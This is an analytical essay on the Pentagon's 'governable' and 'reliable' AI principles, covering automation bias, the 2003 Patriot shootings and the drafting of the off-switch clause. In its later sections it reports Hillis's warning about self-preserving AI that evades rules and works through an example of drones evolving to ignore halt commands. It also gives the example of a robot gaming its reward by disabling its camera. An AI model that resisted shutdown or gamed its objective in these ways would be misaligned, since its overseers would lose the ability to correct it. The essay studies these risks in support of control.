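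Soldiers may even trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that they found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference.

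People can also die when operators distrust a system that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with nearly 300 people on board. The ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified it as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. An operator who has seen 21 false alarms for every real one has more reason to ignore the next alarm than that crew had to disregard AEGIS.

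Studies of automation bias probably disagree partly because they tested different kinds of people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. All four that found no such evidence tested experts on tasks like their own work. This is good news for the department, whose operators are trained and have a great deal at stake.

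But most of these experiments tested whether people follow bad advice, while the deactivation clause often depends on whether they notice a problem without being warned. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin could not measure errors of omission because their participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a hidden defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes it failed visibly. People readily caught the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, and some misread evidence of the defect when they saw it.

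The effort required to intervene also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Operators will probably use an off switch less if it requires going through three menus and entering a supervisor's password than if it only requires pressing a button.

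Users of office agents do interrupt them, and experience seems to help. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic usage data showing that new users of the company's coding agent interrupt about 5 percent of work steps and experienced users about 9 percent. Anthropic attributes the difference to new users approving each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The figures do not show how many of the remaining steps should have been interrupted.

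The research suggests that trained operators can often resist bad advice, but that people are poor at spotting failures that look like success. A human supervisor without a monitor is therefore a weak safeguard against hidden faults. Adding a monitor helps, unless it raises so many false alarms that people start to ignore it.

### When stopping is impossible or dangerous

An enemy can block a drone's stop command by jamming the radio link, so engineers have to decide in advance what the drone does when it loses contact. If it always lands, the enemy can ground the whole fleet with a jammer, but if it carries on, nobody can stop it. A compromise is to let it continue within a set area for a set time, in line with the limits that Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons. A 20-minute timer does not prevent harm, but it limits the time a faulty drone is beyond human control to 20 minutes. The stop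 command also needs protection, since an enemy who can imitate it can easily defeat the drone.

Some munitions cannot be recalled once fired. The board acknowledged in a footnote that the department already used non-AI systems that it could not turn off or recall after a certain point. A missile two seconds from its target may have no safe place to go, and blowing it up in the air scatters debris over whatever is below. The last real chance to disengage such weapons comes before launch, so safety depends mostly on testing and on the decision to fire.

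Swarms make false alarms much worse. Suppose that 100 drones fly together and that each has a monitor with a 2 percent false-alarm rate. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a normal mission is

1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87

so a rule that stopped the whole swarm at any alarm would end 87 percent of normal missions. Stopping only the drone that raised the alarm avoids this, but it fails when the fault lies in the group. Each drone might correctly follow its rule to keep away from its neighbors, for example, while together they drift over a border. No single drone is malfunctioning, so a monitor on each one would find nothing wrong.

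The hardest systems to govern are those that people depend on from moment to moment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the harm from a wrong intervention and the harm from inaction among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible. A ground robot can usually stop safely, but an aircraft that switches off its flight controls will crash. A ship that shuts down its missile defense during an attack may sink, even if the system was malfunctioning, because a defense that misses one missile in five is much better than none.

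Handing control to a person is not always a solution either. In their study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues warn that the handover can become a weak point, and that automation gives pilots less practice at flying in the difficult situations where they may have to take over. A pilot who has not flown by hand for months might get control with only a few seconds to understand what has gone wrong.

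Before engineers build the off switch for these systems, they have to decide what should take over. That might be a simpler autopilot, a second battery nearby, or a crew that regularly practices without the AI. The replacement also needs testing, including at the moment it takes control.

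## What idea of AI danger do the two principles share?

Both principles treat danger as an AI system doing something people did not intend. "Reliable" requires "defined uses," and "governable" refers to an "intended function," to unintended consequences and to "unintended behavior." In its draft, the Defense Innovation Board also called for systems to avoid "unintended harm or disruption," and added in a footnote that this could include harm to the department's own communications or its ability to make decisions. By this standard, a logistics program that cuts a headquarters off from its own data is unsafe, even though a missile that kills the enemy soldiers its operators aimed at is working safely.

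Together, the principles describe a way of managing the gap in four steps. For the supply drone, they would be:

1. *Specify.* The Air Force writes down that the drone carries supplies between two bases, and in what conditions.
2. *Test.* Engineers check that it does this safely, and repeat the checks as the drone changes.
3. *Monitor.* In service, the drone's software or an operator watches for behavior that departs from the plan.
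4. *Intervene.* If the drone departs from the plan, someone or something disengages it or shuts it down.

"Reliable" covers specifying and testing, and "governable" covers monitoring and intervening. The later steps all depend on the specification, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed through all of them. If the Air Force forgets to specify that a drone must keep away from a hospital's helicopter pad, testers will not test for it and the monitor will not raise an alarm. An operator might still object, because people intend many things they never write down. This is a good reason to have a person watching, even one who is slower than the software.

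### Where the idea comes from

The military was already concerned about weapons acting in ways people did not intend. Directive 3000.09 defines an unintended engagement as the use of force that damages "persons or objects that human operators did not intend" to target. Nuclear surety, the set of programs that keep nuclear weapons safe and under authorized control, applies the same idea more strictly by requiring that a weapon work when the proper authority orders it and at no other time. The board cited surety as an example of the extra assurance that high-risk systems receive.

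In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why such precautions sometimes fail. He argued that a system that is both *complex* and *tightly coupled* will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody expected. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can react.

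His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells. In March 1979, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

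The reactor's automatic shutdown stopped the nuclear reaction within seconds, but the core kept producing heat and partly melted. This matters for the deactivation clause because an off switch can work as designed without ending the accident.

Perrow's theory predicts that failure will happen eventually, but not how often. This is a weak prediction, since even a system that fails once in 10,000 years fits it. In practice, the theory is useful as a warning against trusting anyone else's estimate of the failure rate, because such estimates leave out the failures nobody thought to count, which matter most.

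Paul Scharre, who had helped write the department's policies on autonomous systems, applied Perrow's theory to weapons. He defined a failure as a situation in which a system "no longer is behaving in accordance with human operator intention." He called this a loss of effective control, a broad use of the phrase that includes simple malfunctions. He also divided control into the ability to predict what the system will do and the ability to correct it when the prediction is wrong. The two principles follow this division closely, with "reliable" covering prediction and "governable" covering correction.

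Scharre also asked how much damage a system can do before anyone corrects it. He compared two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that someone has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target. A reusable drone with the same fault could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. Because identical weapons run identical software, a whole fleet could also make the same mistake at once, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do.

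These ideas circulated among a fairly small group. Heather Roff, who later worked on the board's draft, and Scharre both contributed to an expert meeting in April 2016, according to *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*, a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, extended the argument from weapons to new military technology. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he predicted that complex and opaque technologies would produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects," which arise from interactions between systems. Military superiority would not help, because deterrence "is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents." He also thought that keeping humans in the loop brought little and declining benefit. In an example from Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), the person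 in charge would discover only after giving the order to fire that a coding error had confused training ammunition with live rounds.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Amodei and others, brought the word "accident" into machine learning. It defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design. In one of its examples, designers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, so the robot switches off its camera. The robot works exactly as specified, but the specification doesn't match what the designers wanted. This differs from the accidents Perrow describes, which start with parts that fail or interact badly.

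### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot shootings, in which automation bias played a part, also show the four steps in practice. Patriot is older than modern machine learning, but it fits the board's broad definition of AI.

Patriot was sent to Iraq to shoot down ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), another panel of department advisers. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and destroyed at least eight.

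The trouble came from Patriot's automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how engineers adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded skies, where it is much easier to misidentify something. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, says the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. He warned against this in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

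At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Both crew members died. McCarthy (2013) describes the sequence of events in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. The Tornado's crew checked that the switches on their identification equipment, which identifies the aircraft as friendly to allied radars, were in the right position. As they descended, the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The system sent an electronic query and got no reply, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defense.

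FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the identification equipment had probably lost power while appearing to work normally. A person approved the shot, as Patriot's semi-automatic mode required. A British defense minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the battery had been following its rules of engagement and that no single cause was to blame.

Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave people time to check each target again. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, this was in effect an order to fire. The interceptor flew toward the false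 track, where its seeker probably found a nearby Navy F/A-18, and killed the pilot.

#### Would "reliable" have prevented the shootings?

Patriot had a defined use, and training exercises had repeatedly shown the department that its identification system worked badly. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. Patriot had therefore been "subject to testing," as the adopted wording requires, but not "tested and assured," as the Defense Innovation Board wanted.

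The board's "domain of use" would also have helped. The designers had planned for heavy missile attacks, in which most of the objects on the radar would be hostile. In Iraq, nine enemy missiles arrived among about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With that many flights and about 60 batteries, the Defense Science Board put the number of times that a battery might observe a friendly aircraft in the millions. Suppose that there were two million, and that Patriot wrongly fired on one in a million. The chance of at least one such shooting would be

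1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,000,000 = 0.86

The number of observations and the error rate are invented, but they show that an extremely accurate system can still be likely to kill a friendly crew. A domain of use therefore has to specify how many friends and enemies the system will encounter, as well as what they look like.

#### Would "governable" have?

An electronic check and a human operator could each have stopped the attack on the Tornado, but neither did. The check failed without anyone noticing, and the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the operators' awareness of other air traffic.

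The F/A-18 case is worse for the principle, because the launchers were already disengaged. The shooting happened when someone re-engaged them with an ambiguous order. "Governable" requires a way to disengage a system, but not a safe way to turn it back on. Patriot's operators can also abort a missile in flight, and an Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not done so. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight. The crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile and probably did not know they had hit an aircraft.

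After that, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defense. The order effectively disengaged the whole Patriot force, which did not fire again in the campaign. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission, so the order also removed most of the protection Patriot was there to provide. Hawley writes that, luckily, no more missiles came.

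The case also raises the question of whose intention counts, because Patriot's designers intended it to fire when a launcher became ready in automatic mode, but the officer did not intend it to fire. An engineer who compared Patriot's behavior on 2 April with its design might have found few discrepancies. McCarthy follows the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that complex systems can have accidents even when no component has failed, so making each part more reliable may not make the whole system safer.

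Some organizations do manage dangerous technology well for decades. Researchers who study "high-reliability organizations" point to aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, and credit their success to habits such as deferring to expertise and learning from small failures. Hawley thinks Patriot units lacked these habits. *Machine Failing* (2024) finds both this theory and Perrow's too narrow for military software, and traces accidents to how the military buys and develops it. Patriot supports all three explanations, because the system was complex, the crews trusted it too much, and its automatic mode came from a weapon with a different purpose.

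### What the model leaves out

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), published while the board was still holding its consultations, offers a useful way to see the gaps. It divides the risks into accidents, misuse and structure. Misuse means that someone uses AI to do harm on purpose. Structural risks come from the way AI changes the situation that people and states are in, and need not involve a bad actor or a faulty machine. GovAI's version of the article gives the destabilizing of nuclear deterrence as an example.

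The two principles barely address misuse. If an officer uses the truck-finder to attack trucks that he knows are full of refugees, the program has worked correctly. The law of war forbids the attack, and the "responsible" principle makes him answerable for it, but neither the "reliable" nor the "governable" principle would stop him.

They also do not cover harm from systems that work as designed. The directive's definition of an unintended engagement includes collateral damage only at "unacceptable levels," so civilian deaths that a commander expected and lawfully accepted do not count. Suppose a new targeting program lets a headquarters carry out 100 strikes a day instead of 20, each within the accepted limits. If the average strike kills as many civilians as before, five times as many will die each day, with no malfunction for a monitor to detect.

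Competition is the hardest of these risks to fit into the model. Suppose two rival navies have missile defenses that wait 40 seconds before firing, and an operator needs 10.5 seconds to stop a mistaken shot, as in the drone example. One navy cuts its wait to 20 seconds to gain an advantage, and the other responds by cutting its own to 10. The second navy's operators can no longer stop a mistake in time, and the first navy now has a reason to do the same. Both systems may have passed every test. In The Cipher Brief's *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre says militaries might pursue autonomous weapons out of fear that others are doing so, and calls such races a failure of collective action.

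Real crises can combine several kinds of risk. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after its satellites registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. The false alarm was an accident, but the Soviet Union had only minutes to respond and could not have trusted an American assurance that there was no attack. Those pressures came from the rivalry between the two countries, and better satellites would not have removed them.

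The Defense Innovation Board knew about these pressures. It warned of unintended escalation and recommended studying "AI competitive and escalatory dynamics" and the commitments that rival states might make to each other. None of this is in the two principles, which apply to one country's systems. Danzig thought that the United States would have to help its opponents control their technology too, since an accident in their laboratories or networks could affect the United States.

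### Is "unintended" broad enough?

The accident model arguably covers more than it seems to. *What are accident and misuse risks?*, an introduction to AI safety, counts it as an accident when people give an AI incomplete instructions, or when it learns a goal that is only close to the one they wanted. On this view, any system that is misaligned, or pursues goals its makers did not want, also shows unintended behavior, so the deactivation clause applies to it. The clause applies whatever the cause of the behavior, which is an advantage in an emergency. An operator should be able to stop a drone heading for a fuel depot without first working out whether it has a broken sensor or the wrong goal.

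This is right as a definition, but the same remedies may not work. Unlike a stuck valve, a system with the wrong goal might conceal that goal or resist correction. The definition also fits competition less well. The result is loosely an accident, because neither navy intended to lose the ability to stop its weapons, but no system has misbehaved and there is nothing obvious to switch off.

Another complaint is that the word "accident" suggests nobody is at fault. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about risks to humanity's survival, one commenter took its author to mean that many disasters would result from negligence rather than intent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's point seems correct, and it also applies to Patriot. Nobody wanted to shoot down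 the Tornado, but the department had known for years that its identification system was unreliable.

Other critics think the whole approach takes the military's purposes for granted. In a related critique, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the idea that war is a technical process to be made more efficient "arguably a subtle cover for the exercise of institutional power and control." The board openly started from the premise that the department "already intends to inflict harm on adversaries, when legal and ethical," and wrote that using AI did not change this.

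That is a reasonable way to write an engineering standard. A standard for car brakes doesn't cover where people should drive, because other rules can. But the department presented these as ethical principles, which makes it easier to mistake a well-tested weapon for a justified one. Brookings saw common ground between the board and the groups that want a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, because both want to prevent systems that run out of control. They don't share that ground on a fully autonomous weapon that works perfectly, which could satisfy both principles and still be illegal under the treaty.

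## Did the authors of the deactivation clause have loss of control in mind?

At least one of them, Danny Hillis, did. Hillis, a computer theorist on the Defense Innovation Board, warned at the meeting where the board approved the principles that AI systems can behave in "self-preserving" ways and get around their designers' rules. He was describing a loss of control in which the system itself resists correction. But the board's draft already contained the clause when he spoke, and most of what the board wrote about it concerns machines that act too fast for anyone to stop them. When the Defense Department adopted the clause, it removed the words that referred to either concern.

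### Three versions of the sentence

The board changed its draft of "governable" during the meeting on 31 October 2019, and the department changed it again before Mark Esper adopted it. Several outlets printed the unamended draft that day as the board's recommendation, including Nextgov in *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI*.

| | Draft before the vote | Board's final text, 2019 | Adopted text, 2020 |
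|---|---|---|---|
| What AI should detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| How the system stops | "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation of deployed systems" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" |
| What calls for stopping it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

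The draft said AI systems should be able to avoid harm "and disengage or deactivate deployed systems." Taken literally, this means the AI does the disengaging. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) took it to mean that a military system should notice when it is going wrong and shut down whatever is causing the problem, and added that existing AI lacked the awareness to do so. The board's final text resolved the ambiguity by naming both humans and automation.

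The adopted text reintroduces the doubt. It says the department will design AI "while possessing the ability" to detect problems and to disengage systems, which could mean that either the AI or the department has this ability. A supply drone that can land itself when it detects a fault is enough under the first reading, while the second requires somebody on the ground to have a way to bring the drone down.

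Dropping "escalatory" made less difference. The words "or other" already extended the clause to every kind of unintended behavior, so the department removed the board's only example without changing the scope. "Consequences" is broader than "harm or disruption," perhaps too broad. If the drone finds an unplanned shorter route, the fuel it saves is an unintended consequence, and under a literal reading of the adopted sentence, the drone should avoid it.

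### What Hillis asked for

The agenda allotted half an hour to the principles. Twelve members attended, five of them by phone, including Hillis. The official minutes name seven people who did most of the talking and mention that technical difficulties made the discussion "challenging." They don't record what anyone said, but press reports do.

According to Defense Daily (2019), Hillis thought the draft needed to say explicitly that a human could reliably deactivate any of the department's AI systems. His reason was that such systems behave in ways their designers struggle to predict. VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon* has the fullest version of his remarks. In it, he said this behavior is sometimes "kind of self preserving" and can fall "out of sync" with what the designer wanted. CSET reported that he had tried to govern these systems himself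 and had watched them discover "very tricky ways around the rules."

A program does not need any wish to survive to behave like this. Suppose engineers improve a drone's software by running many variants and copying each one in proportion to the missions it completes. Operators halt 10 percent of missions for safety, and a halted mission counts as a failure. A variant that obeys the halt command can complete at most 90 percent of its missions, while one that ignores the command can complete them all. In each round, the disobedient variants gain on the others by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If they start as 1 in 1,000, they will be the majority after 66 rounds, because

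1.11^66 ≈ 1,000

when the calculation uses the unrounded factor. Nobody designed the software to resist interruption. The engineers only forgot that their score penalized obedience.

Eric Schmidt, the board's chair, called this the "off button concern," according to FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense*. He proposed wording that would let either a human or an automatic system deactivate an AI that was out of order. The members agreed and approved the report by voice vote. VentureBeat reported an amendment that mentioned only "human disengagement," but the published text uses Schmidt's compromise.

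Hillis therefore got "human," as one of two options, but not "reliable," which appears in none of the three versions of the clause. An off switch that works nine times out of ten arguably satisfies all three. That might be tolerable for an ordinary malfunction, since the operator can press the switch again. But pressing it again will not help if the software has learned to get around the switch, so reliability was the more important half of his request.

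Other members did not seem to share Hillis's alarm. Milo Medin, a Google vice president, told reporters that the draft had already allowed a human to disengage a system, but that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there." Michael McQuade of Carnegie Mellon University, who had presented the principles, said it probably mattered less whether a person or a machine deactivated a system than that something did. He also spoke of "an AI system developing a capability for which it was not intended." This is closer to Hillis's worry but still different, because a system built to find trucks could pick up the ability to recognize faces and still stop when an analyst tells it to.

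Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reports Medin's proposal for a separate system whose only job is to keep the software from ever doing certain things. He told Breaking Defense that this could be conventional software with simple if-then rules, or in some cases hardware that makes an action physically impossible. The outlet compared the hardware version to the gear on early fighter planes that stopped the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way.

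Medin described this as similar to supervising ordinary computer systems, but it addresses Hillis's concern better than the word "human" does, because the gear works regardless of what the gun does. Its weakness is that someone has to list the forbidden actions in advance, and Hillis had complained about systems that get around such lists.

### Footnote 85

The Defense Innovation Board's own written statement about disobedient AI is in footnote 85 of the supporting document, attached to "governable." The board recognized that AI might behave differently from conventional systems, for example in a "flash crash" in which AI systems act against one another. It said it was worth discussing whether the department should design AI "that can be disabled completely." But it objected that the department already used non-AI weapons that it could not call back after a certain point, so "setting a higher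 bar for AI systems could constrain the Department."

But the next sentence states that "concerns over AI systems learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable." The footnote ends, "This is why we chose to frame the principle as written."

It is unclear what "this" refers to. If it means the concern about disobedience, the board was saying that it wrote the clause partly because AI might learn to disobey, and the footnote is strong evidence that it anticipated the problem. But "this" probably refers to the balance between the department's freedom and the risk of disobedience. That would explain why the clause asks for disengagement *or* deactivation, and so allows a system that nobody can switch off completely.

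It is also unclear when the board wrote the footnote. The published document contains the amended principle, so the board may have written the footnote before the meeting or added it afterwards. The phrase "learning and evolving" sounds much like Hillis, who had spoken of systems "exhibiting and evolving" unpredictable behavior. If the board added the footnote in response to him, the footnote and his remarks count as one piece of evidence.

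The argument about existing weapons applies to only some AI systems. A missile's flight is short and commanders know roughly what it will do, so they accept that they cannot recall it. A learning system that has started to disobey may run for months with nobody knowing what it will do. The comparison is a good reason to exempt a missile in flight, even one that uses AI to recognize its target, but not a logistics program or a cyber tool. The board could have required complete shutdown for any system that keeps learning in service and still exempted existing munitions.

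Bloomberg Law's headline, *Pentagon Urged to Create Off Switch for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), fairly summarizes what Hillis wanted, but it simplifies the board's position for the public. The board did not ask for an off switch on every system.

### How the board used AI safety research

The board knew some of the research on AI that escapes correction, and cited work by several of the people doing it. What it took from them was mostly practical:

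- From a 2016 paper on safely interruptible agents by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, it took the finding that some learning systems can learn to behave optimally even though operators interrupt them. It cited a 2017 paper by El Mahdi El Mhamdi and others for an extension to several systems learning together, which it thought especially relevant to military uses in the open world.
- From *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, it took its narrow definition of distributional shift.
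- It pointed to an essay by DeepMind's safety team, which sorts the field into specification, robustness and assurance, for technical problems that researchers had not yet solved.
- From researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, it took a list of characteristics that affect a system's safety, such as how it interacts with other systems and how well people can supervise it.
- It used a 2016 talk by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft for the kinds of failure that designers should expect. It cited an article by Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich on the many ways that a complex, changing environment can make a system fail.
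- It cited Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette* among its sources on nuclear risk and unintended escalation. The report's subtitle includes the phrase "Managing Loss of Control," by which Danzig mainly meant accidents and sabotage.

The interruption papers are the most informative, and they deal with the problem that the disobedient drones illustrate. The board described the difficulty as interrupting a system "without causing suboptimal learning." That phrase can include Hillis's problem, since learning to avoid being switched off is suboptimal. But a reader who did not know the papers would probably think the danger was that a drone would learn its job badly because someone keeps stopping it.

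Two other ideas from safety research appear in the supporting document in much the same way. The board included self-modification in its list of possible failures. The other idea is "mis-specifying a goal or value-function," meaning that engineers give a system the wrong thing to pursue. The document cites this under "reliable" as one of several reasons that predictive software for commanders might perform poorly.

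Together, these two failures could produce a system that resists correction. If engineers give a system the wrong goal and it can rewrite itself, it may remove the parts that let people change the goal. The board did not connect the two failures, and its explanation of "governable" did not consider a system that hides its behavior from the people testing it. The document does mention deception earlier, in a list of things that animals can do, as part of the board's argument that people should not expect machines to think like humans.

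The board came closest to discussing loss of control when it wrote about certification. According to the board, it was still hard to certify continually that systems that learn throughout their lives "do not learn behaviors outside of their intended use and parameters." Such behaviors would include disobedience, but also learning to misclassify buses as trucks, and the board did not suggest that one would be harder to detect than the other.

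### Escalation at machine speed

The board wrote much more about systems that could draw their owners into a conflict. It listed "unintended escalation and speed" first among the ways AI might differ from earlier technology. It warned that time pressure and poorly understood systems could lead to a "flash war," a term that comes from the flash crash, in which automated traders react to one another and a market collapses within minutes. The board thought the risk would grow as the department relied more on machine learning in cybersecurity, particularly in offensive operations and "hack-backs," or counterattacks on an intruder's computers.

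A flash war does not require either side's software to disobey. Suppose two rival states each have a cyber-defense program that answers an attack by disabling one and a half times as many computers as it has just lost. Each answer takes half a second. If a false alarm leads one program to disable 10 computers, the number disabled in the nth answer is

10 × 1.5^n

Both programs are working as designed. An operator who needs 10.5 seconds to detect a problem and stop the program, as in the earlier drone example, cannot prevent the first 21 answers, and the 21st disables about 50,000 computers. An automatic shutdown that takes 3.5 seconds allows only seven answers, and the seventh disables about 170 computers.

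Stopping either program ends this exchange, because each only responds to the other. A deactivation clause is therefore a good remedy for a flash war if the shutdown is fast. The need for speed also shows why Schmidt's compromise made sense, because a switch that only a human could press would have been little use against the danger the board wrote about most.

In the Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019), the Arms Control Association warned the board that AI used to interpret attacks and choose countermeasures could cause "accidental and uncontrolled escalation," perhaps after an enemy had hacked the AI. The association asked for weapons that automatically disarm or return to base when they lose contact with their operators. It also wanted the department never to let AI decide to start a nuclear attack. The board's final text allows automated disengagement but does not require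 it when contact is lost.

The Arms Control Association later read the clause the same way. Michael Klare wrote in its magazine that "governable" mattered to arms controllers because it affected whether commanders could prevent unintended escalation, especially in a nuclear crisis. The association reported that some board members thought the draft "left too much to chance." Klare did not mention self-preserving behavior, so a reader who knew of the meeting only from his account would think the amendment was about escalation too.

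Medin raised a similar concern when he told reporters that the hardest questions would arise in cyber operations. He said the department cannot limit the scope of a cyber operation as it can a physical one, and that linked systems can have consequences that are harder to understand.

Judging by the written evidence, escalation was the main worry. It was the only kind of unintended behavior the board named in the principle. The board mentioned it again in the explanation and made studying it one of its 12 recommendations. It mentioned disobedience in one sentence of a footnote, and even that footnote begins with a flash crash.

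Counting mentions can mislead, though, because an advisory board writing for generals had good reasons to put its most familiar argument first. Loss of control had also occurred to the members. Hillis called unpredictable, self-preserving behavior one of the most dangerous potential aspects of AI, and the others accepted an amendment that day to address his fear of disobedience.

The safeguards the board asked engineers to build are better evidence of what it had in mind. To guard against a system that resists correction, a designer would want a switch that the system cannot reach or influence, and would test the switch against a system that could meet its objective better by defeating it. The board asked for interruptibility, isolation and self-monitoring. The first two would help, but self-monitoring depends on accurate reports from the system that has gone wrong. Medin described the right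 kind of device, an independent monitor, to reporters after the vote. The board foresaw that AI might learn to disobey, but it did not turn that into a requirement.

### Why the department deleted the words

All of this evidence is about what the advisory board thought. Esper adopted five principles but not the board's explanation of them, so footnote 85 shows very little about what the department thought.

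Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave the closest thing to an official reason for the edits. In Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020), he attributed most of the differences to lawyers, who wanted language appropriate for the department, and said the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's version. The article noted that removing "human or automated" might be contentious. Shanahan replied, in effect, that the department had gone further than the board elsewhere. The adopted "traceable" principle requires an appropriate understanding of AI from all "relevant personnel," while the board had mentioned only "technical experts."

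That is a fair point about "traceable," but it does not explain the edits to "governable." Shanahan was describing most of the changes, and the article gives no specific reason for removing "human or automated" or "escalatory," or for replacing "harm or disruption."

A lawyer might have struck out "human or automated" as redundant, since nearly any way of stopping a machine is one or the other, or for fear that critics would quote "human" as a promise that a person could always intervene. The lawyer might have cut "escalatory" because it fits awkwardly in a rule that also covers software for choosing whom to promote. It could also invite arguments about which escalation the department does intend, because threatening to escalate is part of deterrence.

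Any of these would be ordinary legal editing, and none implies that the department considered Hillis's worry and rejected it. Schmidt, who had proposed the compromise, publicly praised the adoption. But Hillis had asked for the change because he thought the draft did not clearly say that a person could switch the system off, and the adopted sentence doesn't clearly say so either.

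## How were the principles turned into rules and tools?

When Mark Esper adopted the principles, the Defense Department had no test for whether a system met them. Over the next four years it produced a memorandum, a set of worksheets, a strategy, a toolkit and a new version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive is the strictest of these because it names senior officials who must approve certain systems, but it applies only to weapons.

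### The Hicks memorandum

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, reaffirmed the principles on 26 May 2021. Her Defense Department memorandum applied them to AI "of any scale," in offices as well as in combat, and set up a program called Responsible AI to put them into practice. The program had six "foundational tenets":

- Governance: the department and each of its parts need clear processes for oversight and accountability.
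- Warfighter trust: users need training, and testers need a framework that includes "real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics, and user feedback."
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: the department manages risk from the purchase of a system onward.
- Requirements validation: officials write Responsible AI into the requirements for new systems, including those that several services share.
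- Ecosystem: the department works with universities, companies and allies.
- Workforce: it hires and trains people who understand Responsible AI.

The tenet on trust adds the most to "reliable," because it names some of what lifelong testing should include, such as confidence metrics. A confidence metric is a program's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. The truck-finder might mark one vehicle as a truck at 95 percent and another at 55 percent, so an analyst knows to check the second one. This is a simple version of the self-monitoring the Defense Innovation Board wanted. It fails when a program gives a wrong answer a high score, as the truck-finder may the first time it is shown a school bus in the snow.

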